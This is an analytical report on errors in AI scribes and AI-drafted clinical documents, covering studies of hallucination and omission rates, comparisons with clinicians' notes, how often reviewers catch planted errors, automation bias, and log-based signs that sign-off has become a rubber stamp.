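Researchers also use different denominators for error rates. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose vendor-affiliated study Fox and colleagues summarise, had 50 doctors examine 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Because these rates are per sentence, they can be far lower than one note in three without contradicting it. If a note has 30 sentences, and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the note is about 36% (1 − 0.9853^30). Real errors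 probably cluster in difficult notes, which would make the share of affected notes smaller, but hospitals still should not read 1.47% as that share.

When two studies use the same unit, their results can be quite close. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians who assessed their own AI-drafted notes reported an omission in 18% of them. The studies' methods differed so much that the agreement may be partly luck.

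In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario, Canada, examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 products named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, including six that missed them in both.

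Twelve of the 20 products (60%) named the wrong drug in at least one note. If each product wrote one note per recording, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes (30% to 60%) contained this error. The products may perform worse in practice than these results suggest, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. Vendors had to declare the notes unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version.

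Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was testing the scribes, not while doctors were using them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That describes the tests fairly, but the province went on to approve all 20 products. Its scoring system gave the accuracy of the notes 4% of the marks, and a vendor could pass with zero for accuracy.

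### AI notes compared with human notes

The Ontario evaluators, Draper and colleagues, and Fox and colleagues did not compare the scribes with clinicians, so their results cannot show whether a scribe makes records worse. Clinicians also mishear, forget and copy old text, and patients were finding errors in their records before scribes arrived. Studies that include both human and AI notes are more informative on this point, but there are fewer of them.

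Reddy and colleagues published a comparison of AI-written and clinician-written notes in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the method. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides care for US military veterans, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes on ten aspects of quality, without knowing whether an AI scribe or a clinician had written them.

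The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives three of the results, scored out of 50. For chest pain, the clinicians averaged 42.2 and the scribes 34.8. For a heart failure visit, the scores were 38.4 and 32.8. The widest gap was for back pain, 43.8 to 20.3, in a recording with background noise. Noise is common in clinics, so a reviewer has good reason to read more carefully after a visit with a crying child or a loud corridor.

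There are some reasons to discount these scores. The clinicians knew that they were writing for a study, or at least were not writing up their own patients, and may have taken more care than usual. Raters can also disagree widely on this type of scale. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes, in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. But random disagreement should make a difference between the groups harder to detect, so it does not readily explain why the clinicians scored higher every time. A low quality score also does not necessarily mean that a note contains errors, because a note can lose marks for poor organisation even if every fact in it is correct.

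Palm and colleagues (2025) counted errors in their own company's or partner's product. They found hallucinations in 31% of the ambient notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same encounters, according to Fox and colleagues. They used a single yes-or-no question, so they may have counted trivial discrepancies in both groups, which could help explain the surprisingly high rate in physicians' notes. The gap between the two figures is more useful than either alone because the same standard applied to both.

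*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, offers the best comparison for hospital stays. It used real patients' records, unlike the scribe tests, which used simulated visits. The researchers randomly chose 100 admissions that lasted three to six days and compared the physician's narrative of each stay with one generated by a language model. Twenty-two attending physicians assessed the narratives without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them.

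The AI narratives contained an average of 2.91 errors, about 60% more than the 1.82 in the physicians' narratives. The average potential harm from a single error was almost identical, at 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 7. Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse were rare in both groups, with six in the AI narratives and five in the physicians'. The average harm score for a whole narrative was low in both groups but higher for the AI (0.84 against 0.36).

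The assessors still rated the two kinds of text about equally, giving the AI narratives 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the physicians' narratives 3.77, a difference that chance could explain. They found the AI text more concise and more coherent, but less comprehensive. This matters for sign-off because a doctor may judge a draft partly by how well it reads, and here the more coherent text also had more errors.

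Williams and colleagues carried out their analysis in July 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. They compared physicians' narratives with AI text that no one had reviewed, as Reddy and colleagues did with visit notes. In ordinary use, a clinician would correct at least some of the errors before signing. These studies can therefore show that reviewers have more to fix in an AI draft than in a typical human text, but not whether the signed record is worse, because that depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

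### Errors that patients found

Patients see the text after sign-off, so the mistakes they report include some that reviewers missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes 44 accounts of AI scribes from members of the public, several about errors that a health professional had not noticed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app and did not recognise in them what they had meant to say.

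The second case is difficult for any reviewer. If the clinician misunderstood the patient in the same way as the software, the draft will match the clinician's memory, and only the patient can tell that it is wrong.

The 44 people chose to respond, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Not all of the accounts were complaints. One person noticed that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

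Errors in AI-drafted text can enter a patient's record even when the rules require review. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which an AI tool produced false diagnoses for a patient in the British health service. The practice appears to have added the text to the patient's record without properly dealing with the factual errors.

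## How often reviewers miss errors, and why

Missed errors usually leave no trace, so a hospital can't tell how many there are by counting the corrections its clinicians make. To measure the *catch rate*, the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer corrects or rejects before sign-off, researchers need to know beforehand which drafts contain errors.

### Four planted errors in messages to patients

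Biro and colleagues came closest to measuring how often reviewers miss errors in AI drafts, in a simulation reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained errors.

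Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

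For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). On average, a physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors.

For each error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the reply without correcting the error. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the content.

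The physicians did not seem to notice how many errors they had missed. Nineteen of the 20 sent at least one reply that contained an error, but in a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use. If a hospital asks its clinicians whether the drafts are safe, they could likewise say yes while missing errors.

The experiment was small. If 13 out of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would miss it in a larger group runs from about 43% to 82%. The average also depends on which four errors the researchers chose. The physicians may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for a reply, or more care because they knew that researchers would look at their work.

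All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of their errors the drafts caused. A tired doctor writing from scratch might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. A comparison group without drafts would have answered that question for the two missed emergencies, and perhaps for the vaccination advice.

### Three minutes to edit a hospital course summary

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied errors the software made on its own. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days, at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. For each admission, they took the hospital course summary written by the patient's own clinicians and had a tool inside the EHR generate another.

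Ten residents edited both versions. A resident first spent ten minutes on the patient's chart, then had three minutes per summary to bring it up to a written standard of complete, concise and cohesive text with no confabulations. Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs. Two physicians judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. Neither the residents nor the senior physicians knew which version came from the software, though they may sometimes have guessed.

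The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, measured as characters altered relative to document length. Their edits also changed the meaning of the AI text less (2.4% compared with 4.9% on an automated measure). Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI summaries were closer to the standard before editing.

However, in 129 of the 200 comparisons, the physicians saw no difference in confabulations between the edited versions. They judged the physician-written summary freer of confabulations in 52 comparisons and the AI summary in 19. Most of these differences were slight, and the physicians rated the physician-written version significantly better on this point in only nine comparisons. The AI summaries scored higher for completeness, and the combined scores for the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

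The residents edited the AI summaries less and left more confabulations in them. Automation bias could explain this, but the AI summaries may also have had more confabulations to begin with. Nobody counted them before editing, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate. Suppose the New York summaries started with as many errors as Williams and colleagues found in San Francisco, an average of 2.91 in the AI versions and 1.82 in the physicians'. If the residents caught half the errors in each, 1.46 would remain in the average AI version and 0.91 in the physicians', even though the residents had reviewed both equally well.

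Small and colleagues acknowledge that their time limits may have inflated the number of errors residents let through. The average AI summary had 282 words, which takes more than a minute to read at 240 words a minute. That left less than two minutes to check it against the chart and edit it. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week would also know more than someone could learn from the chart in ten minutes.

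The time limit was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself. It could have contributed if the AI summaries had more errors, or errors that took longer to verify. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group of residents with more time.

The software was also old by current standards. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole chart at once. The software therefore summarised each note, combined those summaries by day and summarised the differences between days, which frequently put events in the wrong order. The senior physicians attributed many of the confabulations to this kind of mistake and to awkward wording. Models that accept longer inputs should make fewer such errors, but we can infer little from that about what share of the remaining errors a hurried reviewer would catch.

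### Whether experience protects reviewers

Senior doctors may catch more errors than the editors in New York, who were still in training. Experiments with medical images, which have a longer history than experiments with drafted text, give this some support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

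A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had more encouraging results for experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
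|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The false alarms had no visible effect on the very experienced readers, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed in only 30 readings. The AI's errors also differed from those in the mammography experiment. An aneurysm reader had to dismiss one marked spot, while a mammogram reader had to overrule the AI's assessment.

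It is uncertain how far this applies to drafts. Radiologists in such experiments have the image in front of them, while the reviewer of a visit note may have no recording or transcript to check it against. Radiologists have also practised the same judgement the AI is making. For a visit note, knowing the patient could matter more than seniority. A consultant with 30 years of practice can't recognise a wrong but plausible dose from experience alone if they have never met the patient. All the physicians in the messaging experiment were practising primary care doctors, answering the kind of message they see at work.

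### Clinicians and software on the same notes

The closest figures to a catch rate for visit notes come from a vendor preprint by Bergman and colleagues, dated August 2026. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. According to Fox and colleagues, the study used 385 simulated consultations from five countries.

On the most pessimistic reading, the clinicians noticed errors in a quarter of the faulty notes (6.2 ÷ 24.4 = 25%). This assumes that every note the software flagged contained an error, and that the software flagged every note in which a clinician found one. If only half of the flagged notes were faulty, and that half included every note in which a clinician found an error, the clinicians noticed errors in about half of the faulty notes.

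Bergman and colleagues deliberately gave the two methods different sensitivities, so some of the gap reflects what each counted as an error. A different definition can produce a similar, roughly fourfold gap even when nobody overlooks an error. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's team, Vachhani and colleagues, who cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation.

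Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. In a companion preprint by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The evaluators in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) found an average of more than one incorrect statement per human-written note. The study's lead clinician rechecked two of these notes and agreed that one was wrong to call a patient's vomit bilious, since the patient had not said so. The lead clinician saw nothing wrong with the other note.

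Missed errors probably do account for some of the gap. The two clinicians who checked samples for Fox and colleagues were shown possible errors that someone had already picked out, and they accepted nearly all of them as errors. Even if they were too ready to agree, this suggests that clinicians recognise many more errors when someone points them out than when they have to find them alone, as they normally do at sign-off.

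### Why errors get through

Biro and colleagues suggested several reasons why their physicians missed so many errors, including automation bias, burnout, and the assumption that a draft matches what the physician already thinks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists similar mechanisms. But the messaging experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it can't separate their effects. Five possible causes are discussed separately below because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

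**Fluent text** may hide errors because nothing looks out of place. Fox and colleagues give the example of an invented calendar date, which looks like a sign of diligence. They did not measure sign-off, and they say they are inferring from the form of such errors that the errors survive review. William Small told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". Sánchez considers this effect plausible but found no study that tested it. A direct test would put the same errors into polished and clumsy versions of a draft and compare how often reviewers catch them.

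Fluency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At least 13 of the 20 physicians in the messaging experiment missed a misspelled drug name, which is a visible flaw. Physicians also signed dictated notes that still had question marks in place of missing words, long before language models. Some reviewers may not read closely enough for fluency to matter.

Reviewers may be more likely to miss **rare errors** because they seldom see them. Some experimental evidence supports this, though it comes from mammography. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high proportion of cancers. Without AI, they detected a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised more false alarms. Both results would make sense if people become readier to see a problem when problems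 are common. But the radiologists also knew that a false alarm in the study would not send a healthy woman for further tests, which could have had the same effect.

Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Yet four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained a significant error, probably a much higher proportion than doctors would see in a well-functioning service. If doctors do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, they may catch less than the measured one third in everyday work.

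**Time pressure** is a plausible reason reviewers miss errors, but the studies here provide only indirect evidence. Small and colleagues gave everyone three minutes, so their study can't show how the amount of time affects review. In the mammography study, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds, and the radiologists detected 7% fewer of the cancers. This doesn't show that reading faster made them miss more, because the AI's advice may have caused both changes. An experiment on time pressure would have to give comparable reviewers the same drafts and different amounts of time.

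Reading a draft may change the doctor's **memory** of the visit, which makes checking the draft from memory less useful. Suppose the doctor with the coughing patient reviews the note at the end of the day. The draft wrongly lists the blood-pressure tablet as current, and after reading it the doctor "remembers" that the patient takes it. The doctor would sincerely believe that the note matched the conversation. More time would not help, because the draft has already changed the memory that the doctor is checking it against.

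This remains a conjecture for AI drafts. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who do not recognise their own notes or remember a patient at the next visit. These reports suggest that clinicians form weaker memories when they don't write the note, which is a different problem from remembering something false. Researchers could separate the two by asking clinicians what they recall before and after they read a draft with a planted error.

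**Trust** grows as a reviewer sees one correct draft after another. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. This is their informed opinion rather than a measured result. The messaging experiment measured trust, but the published summaries do not show whether the physicians who trusted the drafts more also missed more errors. Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not prevent misplaced trust. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

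Some of this trust is reasonable, but reviewers who miss errors will trust the tool too much. A doctor who has found no errors in 200 drafts can't tell from that record alone how many they missed. If the doctor catches every error, the true error rate is unlikely to be above 1.5%, but if the doctor catches only a third of errors, it could be as high as about 4.5%.

### How many errors remain after review

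The share of signed documents that still contain an error after review is the *residual error rate*. It depends on p, the share of drafts with an error, and c, the catch rate:

residual error rate = p × (1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 30% of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct or reject 15 of them, and the other 35 (3.5%) enter the record or reach a patient with an error. If 30% of drafts were wrong, close to the share in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the same catch rate would leave errors in 21% of signed documents.

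A catch rate of 30% is within the range of available results, but each result has a serious weakness as an estimate for AI drafts in ordinary use.

| Study | Text | Rough catch rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Dictated notes from 2016 | 49% of clinically significant errors | Transcriptionists had already corrected the notes, and no language model wrote them |
| Biro and colleagues | Drafted replies to patients | 33% of erroneous drafts | Twenty physicians and four planted errors |
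| Bergman and colleagues | Ambient scribe notes | 25% of faulty notes, on the pessimistic reading | The software and the clinicians may have counted different things as errors |

The error rate of the drafts is just as hard to measure. Medical Economics reports that 94.7% of the 356 notes in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues were free of significant errors. The physicians were assessing their own notes and could only report the errors they noticed, so the remaining 5.3% may be closer to p × c than to p. If they noticed a significant error in 30% of the notes that had one, the true share was about 18%. Any study that relies on the same kind of reviewer to measure both the tool's errors and the success of review will underestimate the tool's error rate.

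The formula also shows that a more accurate tool can reduce errors more than review does. In the illustration, reviewers reduce the error rate from 5% to 3.5%, so a tool that made errors in fewer than 3.5% of its drafts would leave fewer errors in the record even if nobody reviewed the drafts.

Fewer errors might not mean less harm, however. Suppose 4% of the first tool's drafts contain a minor error and 1% a dangerous one, and reviewers catch a quarter of the minor errors and half of the dangerous ones. The overall catch rate is still 30%, and after review 3% of documents have a minor error and 0.5% a dangerous one. Now suppose the other tool makes minor errors in 2% of drafts and dangerous errors in 1%, and nobody reviews them. Its total error rate is lower, at 3% rather than 3.5%, but it leaves twice as many dangerous errors.

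In that example, reviewers are better at catching dangerous errors than minor ones, but the messaging experiment doesn't support this assumption. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, at least as many as missed any other error. Health systems would need separate catch rates for minor and dangerous errors to say how much harm review prevents.

The catch rate may also fall when the tool improves, if rarer errors and growing trust make reviewers less careful. Suppose an update lowers the share of erroneous drafts from 5% to 4%, and reviewers, reassured, now catch only 10% of them. Errors then remain in 3.6% of signed records, up from 3.5% before the update. If the update had lowered the share of erroneous drafts below 3.5%, fewer signed records would contain errors than before, even if reviewers caught none.

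These calculations assume that reviewers never make a correct draft worse. They sometimes will, for example by changing a dose that was right, so a full estimate of the benefit of review would have to subtract the errors that reviewers introduce. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access evidently failed to use many of its good answers. However, diagnosing a written case is a different task from checking a note.

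A note with several errors is harder to correct fully. If a reviewer has an even chance of catching each error independently, a note with two errors has only a one in four chance of being fully correct after review. This would often matter, because the faulty notes in the audit by Fox and colleagues averaged about 1.5 distinct errors by the lowest estimate. A reviewer who finds one mistake may also feel they have checked enough and sign before finding the other.

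## Signs that approval has become a formality

A hospital can't calculate a catch rate from everyday use, but it has the drafts, the signed versions and the EHR's logs. Managers could search these for signs of a *rubber stamp*, a sign-off without a check capable of finding an error.

Signing a draft without checking it often produces the same record as reviewing it carefully. If the draft is correct, a doctor who reads every line and one who reads nothing may both sign it unchanged.

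### Drafts signed without edits

The simplest signal is the share of drafts that clinicians sign unchanged. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured this share in a pilot at UC Davis Health, a university health system in California. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356.

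| Error in the draft | Notes affected (of 356) | Notes where physicians rated it 4 or 5 for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something from the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Taylor and colleagues rated errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could cause if nobody corrected them, and treated a 4 or 5 as serious. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

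The threshold for a serious error was fairly high. A false statement that a patient was on methadone, an opioid, scored 3, so a note with that error alone could still be among the 94.7%. The ratings also apply to the drafts, so they don't show how many signed notes contained a serious error.

The scribe's vendor measured how many words the physicians changed, but technical problems limited its figures to 960 individual notes. The median change was 9.0% of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

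Bala (2026), an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, takes the unedited notes as evidence that doctors relax when a tool is nearly always right, in the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* That may be true, but the figure is also consistent with excellent review.

If the 960 notes were typical, physicians left about 1,120 of the 7,545 notes unedited. If the 356 rated drafts were typical, about 400 drafts had a serious error. If errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 unedited notes entered the record with a serious error. If physicians instead read every draft closely and left only the clean ones untouched, none of the unedited notes had a serious error. The share of notes left unedited is 14.9% in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened.

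Enough drafts were clean for the second explanation to be possible. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, yet they edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had figures. If both samples were typical, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite having no concerns about the drafts (68% + 85% − 100%). Physicians who change that many acceptable notes might well leave a note alone only when they are fully satisfied with it. However, they may have missed errors in some of the apparently clean drafts.

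If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited drafts, physicians edited about 340 of the 400 drafts that contained them, but the edit rate doesn't show whether they corrected the errors. In the messaging simulation, some physicians edited a reply and left its error in place.

Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes, since a change could mean that physicians have become less vigilant. A manager has good reason to ask why a doctor who used to edit most drafts has suddenly stopped, but the product may have improved. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, describe a scribe from their company, Knowtex, that learns from each clinician's signed notes and edits. With such a product, editing should decline even if clinicians read as carefully as before.

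### How much clinicians edit

The percentage of a draft that a clinician changes depends on the method of calculation. The vendor at UC Davis counted every word added, replaced or deleted, and divided the total by the length of the final note. Kang and Zhang measure how much of the draft remains in the final note. Suppose a 200-word draft omits that the patient has stopped taking a blood-pressure tablet, and the doctor adds 20 words about it. The doctor changed 9% of the note (20 ÷ 220) by the first method, but accepted 100% of the draft by the second. The second method therefore misses corrections of omissions, the most common error in the UC Davis ratings.

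Knowtex reports that clinicians accepted 97.99% of its draft content across more than a million signed visits. The figure would have been 100% if every clinician had signed without reading. Kang and Zhang call the clinician's review "an exhaustive expert evaluation performed on every encounter", but a health system can't assume that when checking whether clinicians review drafts at all.

Kang and Zhang acknowledge that accepted text isn't necessarily correct, and that readers can't tell how much of it was substantive rather than template wording that clinicians never intended to change. They suggest using high acceptance combined with almost no review time to detect rubber-stamping, but they don't publish review times.

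Heavy editing can be equally misleading. At UC Davis, the ear, nose and throat doctors gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, but in the vendor's data, doctors in that specialty changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. There were only three such doctors, and the ratings and editing data may cover different notes. Still, the doctors who edited most heavily reported no errors of concern, so they were probably adding detail or rewriting the drafts to suit their specialty.

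Other studies suggest that clinicians edit for many reasons. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected errors but also rewrote text to fit their specialty's conventions, especially when their notes faced close billing or legal scrutiny. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 175 clinicians (84.5%) edited moderately, while 28 (13.5%) made much larger changes, probably because they restructured whole drafts. Ranking these clinicians by how much they edited could mostly measure differences in their writing habits.

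Small edits can matter more than large ones. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Changing "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" adds one word but could lead the next doctor to order another test.

Sorting edits by what they do would be more informative. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to split a clinician's revision of a hospital course summary into individual edits and characterise each one. The researchers tell the model that an edit may be purely stylistic, add information that the chart does not support, or introduce a new error. A hospital could use this method to measure how often its doctors correct a drug or diagnosis, but not how often they miss one that is wrong.

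Even edits that reviewers consider important may not improve a document much. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians oversaw notes and patient messages produced by an AI system and by human clinicians. They believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. However, the physicians consistently corrected confabulations, so their review was useful in a way that those ratings may not have measured.

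### Time between opening and signing

A very short review time is more informative than a long one. The average AI summary in the New York study takes more than a minute to read. If a doctor opens and signs one of that length within five seconds, they can't have read it in that time, though they may have read it earlier, for example in the scribe's own window before pasting it into the EHR. If a draft stays open for ten minutes, the doctor may have been reading it carefully or talking on the phone.

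Hospitals also need to know how their software measures time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments at Inova, a US health system. They measured editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement to the signature, excluding any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. They also excluded notes that contained text but showed zero editing time, because they considered that implausible.

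These rules make sense for measuring workload but would be poor at detecting approval without review. They would exclude any doctor who signs a note without editing it, whether the doctor left it unread or read it all carefully and found nothing to change.

Signing time can be stronger evidence when it is far too short for any individual review. An example from health insurance involves an older claims system, not AI documentation. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the US insurer Cigna used to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds.

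The number of denials also suggests that approval has become a formality. According to ProPublica, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim, which is not enough time to open a patient's file, read it and form a medical opinion.

Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a separate public statement, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received the care, and automatically paid 94% of the claims. It said medical directors reviewed claims with mismatched codes, and doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. It described the software as simple sorting technology that used no algorithms or AI. The statement did not give a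 different figure for the time doctors spent on each denial.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge let part of the case continue but found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the plaintiffs had not yet filed their argument for a class action.

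The 1.2-second average is strong evidence that doctors did not review these claims individually, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the software applied Cigna's coverage rules correctly, a doctor who read the file might have reached the same result. The time a doctor spends on a clinical draft will seldom be such clear evidence. A doctor who spends 40 seconds on a note from a visit they have just finished may have checked the medication and the plan, or may have skimmed the text without checking anything.

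### Whether the reviewer opened the source

If an EHR logs which parts of a chart the signer opened, the log can help identify hospital course summaries that were signed without being checked. A doctor who has never met the patient and signs a summary without opening any of the underlying notes can't have checked it against the chart. But a doctor who wrote many of those notes during the week may already know what they contain.

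If the log shows that the doctor opened a note, that is only weak evidence that they checked the draft summary against it. The doctor may have opened the note to look up a phone number, or read about the antibiotic and missed that the summary left out an allergy.

Doctors check visit notes mainly against memory, which leaves no log, so a doctor who never opens the transcript may still check every note well. An unopened transcript is a more useful sign when the reviewer was not in the room, such as an intern checking notes from a ward round they missed. The hospital would need to know whether the intern opened the transcript, and the vendor may have that information.

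### Corrections after signing

When someone corrects a factual error in a signed document, the hospital knows that review failed at least once and can find out what kind of error it was and how long it stayed in the record. The hospital has to separate these corrections from routine additions, such as a test result that arrived after the doctor signed.

The number of corrections depends on how many people look for errors. If a clinic encourages patients to read their notes, corrections may rise even though its doctors review drafts as well as before. A clinic with no corrections may have excellent notes, or patients who never read them. Staff may also mislabel errors. In Healthwatch England's account, staff called a wrong diagnosis a typo. If they also recorded it as one, anyone counting serious errors would miss it.

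### Clinicians' accounts of their own checking

A hospital can also ask clinicians how much they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, conducted between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries.

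These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before entering them into the record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected.

Users who trusted the accuracy of AI text more tended to check less of it. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the most trusting users always checked the least. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.53 to −0.06, so the relationship could be quite strong or almost absent. Trust may make people check less, but people who check less may also come to trust the tool because they find fewer errors.

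Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. The error may have made them more careful. But people who check more also have more chances to find an error, so a clinician who reports never having seen one may not be looking closely.

Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest. Suppose a doctor produces 100 documents, ten of which contain an error, and checks 70 of the 100 line by line. About three of the faulty documents will go unchecked if the doctor picks the 70 at random, but possibly none will if the doctor can tell which documents are risky. Checking 70% of documents line by line could therefore be either a sensible use of limited time or a serious gap in review.

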